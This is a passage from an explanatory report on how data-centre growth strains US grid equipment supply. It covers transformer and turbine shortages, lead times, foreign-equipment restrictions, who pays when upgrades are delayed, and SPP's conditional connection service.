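This competition for workers can raise other customers' bills even when a data centre pays for all of its own upgrades. Suppose a utility spends $200 million a year on skilled labour, and competition forces it to raise pay by 10%. Its customers would owe another $20 million a year, almost as much as the $20.6 million that shifted to them in the shared-upgrade example. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that demand from data centres is also raising construction costs for homes and other businesses.

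A minimum demand charge doesn't recover this cost, because it falls on the utility's ordinary payroll and on other people's building projects. A connection contract could require the data centre to fund additional apprentices at the utility and its contractors. If the utility began a five-year rebuild of the lines for the campus in January 2027, a line worker who started training that month could qualify by January 2031, a year before the rebuild finished.

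## What happens when the money is committed but the works are late?

A large transformer takes about two and a half years to reach a US buyer, and GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, is now booking deliveries for 2031. A data centre that has paid for all its grid upgrades still has to wait for such equipment. It can pay extra to be served first, but while factories are working at their limit, that mostly makes another buyer wait. The utility can shorten the wait by connecting the data centre before finishing the works, on condition that the data centre loses power when the grid is full.

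### Ten transformers and fifteen buyers

Suppose manufacturers can make ten large transformers this year at a cost of $5 million each, and ten utilities each want one. One utility would pay up to $15 million, the next $14 million, and so on down to $6 million. There are enough for everyone, so competition keeps the price near $5 million. Then five data-centre developers arrive, each willing to pay $20 million.

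| Situation | Price of each transformer | Who gets one |
|---|---|---|
| Ten utilities only | About $5 million | All ten utilities |
| Five developers join | Just over $10 million | Five developers, five utilities |
| Every buyer gets another $5 million to spend | Just over $15 million | The same ten buyers |
| Manufacturers make five more | About $5 million | All fifteen |

The developers' money doubles the price of a transformer, but manufacturers still make only ten. Five utilities go without, and the other five pay twice as much, which they eventually recover from their customers. If manufacturers kept the price at $5 million and served buyers in the order they applied, five buyers would still go without, but they would be the last five to apply.

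Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University, who studies the shortage, expects real transformers to go to "whoever can pay the highest premium" (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). Utilities have to outbid developers who can pay more for speed, and he says the premium ends up on electricity bills (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*).

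Prices fit this account. Power transformers cost 77% more in 2025 than in 2019, according to POWER Magazine. Higher copper and steel prices explain part of the increase, but *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, finds that manufacturers' margins on power transformers have also grown fourfold. Much of the extra money has therefore gone to the manufacturers.

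Charging a data centre for its own upgrades doesn't recover this cost. Even if the 500 MW campus pays today's inflated prices for its equipment, the utility's other customers also pay inflated prices when an old suburban transformer needs replacing.

The argument also weakens the case for making data centres bring their own power. Liu and Mays (2026), in *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints*, model two neighbouring regions, based on PJM and New York, that share a limited supply of turbines and transformers:

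plants built for the grid + plants built by data centres ≤ plants the equipment allows

Once the equipment limit is reached, each plant that a data centre builds for itself means one fewer can be built elsewhere. In the model, requiring data centres to build their own plants therefore has little effect on overall welfare if the price of capacity reflects the shortage. But the requirement can do more good than flexible demand if regulators cap that price, as PJM does, and equipment becomes very scarce. Data centres then face the full cost of new capacity only if they have to build it. However, the requirement can also draw equipment away from the neighbouring region. The model is better at showing how these effects arise than at estimating their size, because its equipment limit comes from the shortfall in a PJM auction and not from factory data.

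### When money does add supply

The example assumes that manufacturers can't make more than ten transformers. That is realistic for a year or two but not for a decade, because high prices give manufacturers a reason to expand. *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Hitachi Energy is building a $528 million transformer factory in Mississippi. Production starts in 2029, and the factory will make transformers for lines of up to 230 kilovolts, so it won't directly help with the largest units.

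Manufacturers are cautious about expanding because they could be left with idle factories if the boom ends. In October 2025 GE Vernova was expanding its turbine output to 20 gigawatts a year but did not yet see a reason to go further, Utility Dive reported. A long-term order with a deposit that the buyer forfeits if it cancels can reduce the risk of expanding, whereas a higher bid for an existing production slot does not, because the deposit pays for part of the new factory even if demand falls.

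Governments can share the risk too. In April 2026 the President determined under the Defense Production Act that transformers, the steel in their cores, and circuit breakers are essential to national defence (Federal Register, 2026). The Act allows the federal government to support new production by buying goods or committing to buy them.

Manufacturers say shortages of raw materials and technical workers are also slowing their expansion, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). Money for training would ease the shortage of workers, though not for several years. Simpler designs could help sooner. Manufacturers build most large transformers to order, so a utility often can't use one that another utility no longer needs. If utilities agreed on a few standard models, factories could make them faster and owners could share spares.

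Early payment can also shorten a single project. Suppose state approval for an upgrade takes three years, its transformer takes two and a half, and the final construction takes one. If the utility orders the transformer when it applies for approval, the upgrade takes four years. If it orders after approval, the upgrade takes six and a half. A utility may wait because its customers might have to pay for a custom-built transformer that it never uses. A deposit from the data centre can cover that risk.

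Regulators could also let the shortage pass before connecting more data centres. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that data-centre growth has modestly lowered residential prices in the United States, but warns that supply constraints could change this. If the constraints are temporary, regulators can avoid price increases by delaying connections or charging data centres the inflated cost of expansion. Delay helps other buyers of equipment more than charging does, because data centres that pay the inflated cost still compete with them for supplies.

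### Current waiting times

| Equipment | Typical wait | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers, average | 128 weeks | Mid-2025 |
| The biggest power transformers | 3 to 5 years | Mid-2026 |
| Transformers that connect power plants | 144 weeks | Mid-2025 |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | About 151 weeks | Late 2023 |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks on average, but 2 to 3 years for some data-centre equipment | Early 2026 |
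| Large gas turbines from GE Vernova | Delivery in 2031 | August 2026 |

The average wait for a power transformer rose from about 78 weeks in early 2022 to 127 weeks in late 2023, according to Wood Mackenzie. The average had barely changed by mid-2025, but waits for the biggest units, which range from three to five years (The Next Web, *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*), seem to have kept growing. Delivery adds time too, because a large transformer can weigh 400 tons and the United States has only about ten railcars suited to carrying some of them (Cobb County Courier, *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*).

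The circuit-breaker figure, from the same article, is three years old and may no longer hold. Switchgear isolates faults and directs power around a site. The switchgear waiting times come from Giga Energy's *Lead time delays for data centers*, a supplier's blog that relies partly on contractors' quotes.

Turbine makers are even further behind. Jaffe (2026) reports that in one quarter of 2026 GE Vernova shipped 3 gigawatts of gas turbines and signed orders and reservations for another 20 gigawatts. Its backlog reached 116 gigawatts, which would take nearly six years to build at 20 gigawatts a year. Siemens Energy had 69 gigawatts on order and Mitsubishi had 35. Some buyers hold reservations instead of firm orders, so part of the backlog may disappear if data-centre plans shrink.

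The shortage could worsen by 2030. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) compares the equipment the United States will need with the materials likely to be available for making it. If demand grows quickly, the country will be almost 15% short of transformers and 30% short of other equipment, such as inverters and backup power systems, Tuddenham reports. Data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the gap. If demand grows modestly, there will be enough transformers.

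Yao and Dvorkin worked from data on materials because manufacturers rarely publish data on their factories, which makes the forecast of a copper shortage from 2027 less certain than it sounds. An ordinary transformer contains about 66 tons of copper per gigavolt-ampere of capacity, roughly enough to carry a gigawatt. Even at $12,000 a ton, that copper would cost less than $1 million, a small part of the transformer's price, so manufacturers could outbid many other users for it. The special steel in a transformer's core is harder to replace, and only one US mill makes it.

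### Restrictions on foreign equipment

US factories met only 20% of the country's demand for large power transformers in 2025, according to RMI's *Solving the Gridlock*. On 26 August 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that could stop utilities and data centres from buying some foreign-made transformers.

The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) covers equipment such as transformers, circuit breakers, turbines, inverters, batteries and backup generators. It applies to power plants and the transmission system, including lines of 69 kilovolts or more, but not to local distribution. To block a purchase, the Energy Secretary must find that the equipment, or a critical part or service, comes from a supplier linked to a "Covered Foreign Entity" and that the purchase poses a security risk. These entities include countries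 under a US arms embargo, such as China, and the Secretary can add others.

As Fox Business' *Trump order could force US utilities to replace foreign power equipment* points out, the order therefore does not ban all foreign equipment. The Energy Department may also publish a list of approved suppliers. Its detailed rules are due by about 24 December 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026), so in early December buyers still don't know which suppliers they will have to avoid.

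Lawyers expect the order to make projects slower and more expensive (Law360, *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos*). In the earlier example, a ban that removed two of the ten transformers would leave seven buyers without one and raise the price to just over $12 million. The real effect on large transformers may be smaller, because the United States imports many of them from allies such as South Korea and Mexico. The supply of batteries and inverters depends more on China, and allied manufacturers may still use Chinese parts.

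Trabish (2026) reports in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* that industry groups support the aim of a secure grid but want the rules to depend on what equipment can do, not on where it comes from. Their objection is convincing for a basic transformer, which is mostly steel, copper and oil, but less so for an inverter that its maker can update over the internet.

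The order also lets the Energy Department make owners replace equipment already in service. That would add buyers to a market short of supply, although the Secretary must first consider whether secure replacements are available.

### What has delayed real projects?

Waiting times for equipment don't show how many data centres have been delayed. Webhosting.today's *Up to half of US data centers planned for 2026* (2026) attributes delays at up to half of the year's planned sites to electrical equipment. Its reasoning is that a data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, while a transformer takes two and a half to five years to arrive. But the estimate is an upper limit, published in April with most of the year still to come, and developers can order transformers before they announce a site.

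Other evidence points to other causes:

| Cause | Evidence | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Grid works | Two finished data centres in Santa Clara, California, stood empty in late 2025 while the city's utility carried out a $450 million upgrade | One city |
| Permits and land access | Project Jupiter's air permit; the surveys for Maryland's Piedmont line | Individual cases |
| Local opposition | Data Center Watch counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025 | Doesn't count other causes |
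| Workers | Contractors report shortages | Few figures on the resulting delay |
| Finance and weaker demand | Microsoft dropped some leases in early 2025, according to analysts at TD Cowen | The company's reasons are disputed |

The analysts said Microsoft had cited delays to buildings and power when it ended some of the leases, but they also suspected that it had more computing space than it needed. A stated cause may not be the real one, because a company that wants to leave a contract has a reason to blame the power supply.

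A single delay can also have several causes. In the earlier timeline, the transformer adds two and a half years if the utility orders it after approval, and nothing if it orders at the start. An engineer could blame that delay on the factory, the slow permit or the utility's caution. Ending the equipment shortage would therefore save less time than the total delay companies attribute to it.

Politics may soon matter more. The analytics firm Orennia estimates that 191 gigawatts of planned data centres, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, face new risk after the November 2026 elections (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). The figure measures exposure rather than cancellations, and many of those projects might never have been built anyway.

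The evidence suggests that equipment is a common cause of delay, but not that it is the main cause everywhere. When a new line crosses private land, getting approval and access can easily take longer than getting the transformer.

### Who pays during the delay?

A minimum demand charge generally starts when service begins. If the utility is late, the data-centre operator pays nothing for power it can't use, but the utility's investors still need a return on what the utility has spent. Utilities usually add this financing cost to the price of the project and recover it later.

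Suppose the utility has spent $300 million on the campus's upgrades when a missing transformer stops work for two years. At a 7% return, financing that $300 million during the delay adds about $43 million to the $400 million cost. At the 12% annual rate used earlier, the yearly charge rises from $48 million to about $53 million. Under average pricing, the other customers pay 95% of the increase. FERC sometimes lets a utility collect its return during construction instead, in which case customers pay about $21 million a year for equipment that isn't working yet.

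If the campus has paid the $400 million in advance, it bears the financing cost itself. But the contract has to make it pay the actual cost, not just the estimate. If the works cost 20% more than estimated and the campus owes only the estimate, the extra $80 million goes into shared prices, at about $9.6 million a year.

The campus may also be late. AEP Ohio's data-centre customers owe the construction costs only if they cancel or delay by more than 12 months. If the upgrades are ready but bills start only when the campus opens, an 11-month delay costs other customers $44 million. Texas's proposal to start transmission charges as soon as the capacity is ready would recover part of that cost.

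If the campus cancels during construction, the transformer shortage slightly reduces the potential loss, because the utility can probably use a spare transformer at another site with a suitable voltage and design. A half-built line is worth far less.

The harder case is a delay so long that the data-centre operator wants to leave. Making the operator pay for works that may never be built seems unfair, but releasing it would leave other customers with the bill. A contract could set a date after which the operator may leave, and make the utility's investors bear the loss if the utility caused the delay. If an equipment manufacturer or a state commission caused it, neither the operator nor the utility is at fault, so the contract has to assign that risk in advance.

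FERC's standard contract for power plants is a partial model. A utility that accepts a developer's construction dates can owe 0.5% of the cost of the works for each day it is late, up to 20%. On the campus's $400 million of upgrades, that would be $2 million a day, reaching the $80 million limit after 40 days. Utilities seldom have to accept those dates, though, and a regulator would need to stop them from passing the damages on to customers. A penalty can't make a transformer arrive sooner, and its main benefit is to give the utility a reason to order early and promise only dates it can meet.

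### Connecting before the works are finished

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) now lets data centres in the central United States start before their grid upgrades are complete. FERC approved this arrangement, called Conditional High Impact Large Load Service, on 5 June 2026.

SPP used to require customers to have enough power plants to serve their demand, and connecting those plants often required years of network upgrades, Utility Dive reports. Under the new service, a data centre can use whatever transmission capacity is free for up to seven years while it waits for the upgrades or for its own plant. In return, SPP can cut the data centre's supply when lines are full or in a grid emergency.

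The service covers sites of at least 50 MW connected above 69 kilovolts, and sites of at least 10 MW at lower voltages, according to Certrec's *FERC Approves SPP Non-Firm, Large-Load Transmission Service*. SPP cuts service to these customers before it cuts service to anyone with firm service. They must obtain firm service within the seven years or lose their eligibility. SPP has also set up a 90-day process for studying large loads that bring new generation or rely on existing or planned plants, the American Public Power Association reports.

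Suppose the 500 MW campus is in SPP's region and its upgrades will take five years. The table compares how much electricity it would get during that time, as a share of what it would use at full power.

| Choice | Electricity in the first five years |
|---|---|
| Wait for firm service | None |
| Conditional service, cut to 400 MW for 100 hours a year | 99.8% |
| Conditional service, cut off completely for 400 hours a year | 95.4% |

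Even frequent cuts to its power cost the campus much less than waiting. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), an analysis of sites across the continental United States, finds that how soon a site gets power matters more than what its energy costs. A developer can therefore gain by accepting less reliable power, or paying for backup, to start earlier. Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, expects customers who can adjust their demand to get power faster in other regions too.

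The conditional service lets more customers use existing equipment, which a higher bid for a transformer does not. If the data centre pays for that use, it can help lower other customers' share of grid costs, though it may still raise energy prices.

FERC found SPP's service reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. Four months later it rejected most of PJM's curtailment plan. SPP's customers choose the weaker service for a limited time, whereas PJM would have imposed it on sites that opened after a certain date.

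Even with conditional service, the campus needs its own substation and has to wait for that substation's transformers and breakers. It also can't be sure how often SPP will cut its supply, particularly if other data centres take up the same spare capacity. The service might be of little use on a line that is full for several months a year.

The seven-year limit may also be hard to enforce. If a major line is still waiting for approval in year seven, SPP would have to withdraw service from a working campus, and local officials would probably press it to make an exception. Repeated extensions would make the temporary service permanent, and the campus would have less reason to pay for the upgrades.

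SPP also has to be able to rely on the cuts. Liu and Mays studied a related arrangement in which a data centre needs less capacity if it promises to reduce its demand. They found that a data centre could save more by overstating its flexibility than it would expect to pay in penalties for breaking that promise. Equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect the site would be a better safeguard than a fine.

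### Batteries, existing lines and temporary generators

On-site batteries can keep a campus running during brief cuts in its grid supply. If it has to reduce its grid use by 100 MW for four hours, it needs a 400 megawatt-hour battery. At an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour, that costs $100 million, a quarter of the cost of the network upgrades. To replace all 500 MW for four hours, it would need $500 million of batteries, and they would run out if the cut lasted until the next day.

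Batteries also need inverters, which may be in shorter supply than transformers by 2030 and are covered by the executive order on foreign equipment. A campus that buys batteries to avoid one queue could end up waiting for inverters instead.

Utilities can sometimes get more capacity from transformers they already own. Heat limits how much power a transformer can carry, and utilities often set a fixed limit that is safe on a hot day. With sensors that track the transformer's temperature, an operator can let it carry more on a cold day. Yao and Dvorkin find that this gives targeted but partial relief from the shortage. It helps least on the hottest afternoons, when demand is often highest, so it works best alongside conditional service. The campus could use the extra capacity for most of the year and cut back in a heatwave.

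In September 2026 the Energy Department committed $1.9 billion to 31 projects that aim to get more power through existing lines, Tuddenham reports. JPMorganChase estimates that the grid needs about $1 trillion of investment by 2035, so these projects can postpone some new works but not replace most of them.

Temporary generators can supply a campus that has no grid connection. Large turbines take too long to arrive, so developers look to smaller machines. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* gives a wait of one to three years for new gas engines, which are easier to add in stages but can produce more emissions. Rented turbines are available sooner but need air permits.

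Temporary power is usually expensive. If it costs $50 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, the 500 MW campus pays an extra $219 million a year. That may be acceptable to a company whose servers would otherwise sit idle, and other customers don't pay directly for the wait. A rental company can move the turbines to another site once the grid connection is ready, so the same machines could supply several campuses in turn.
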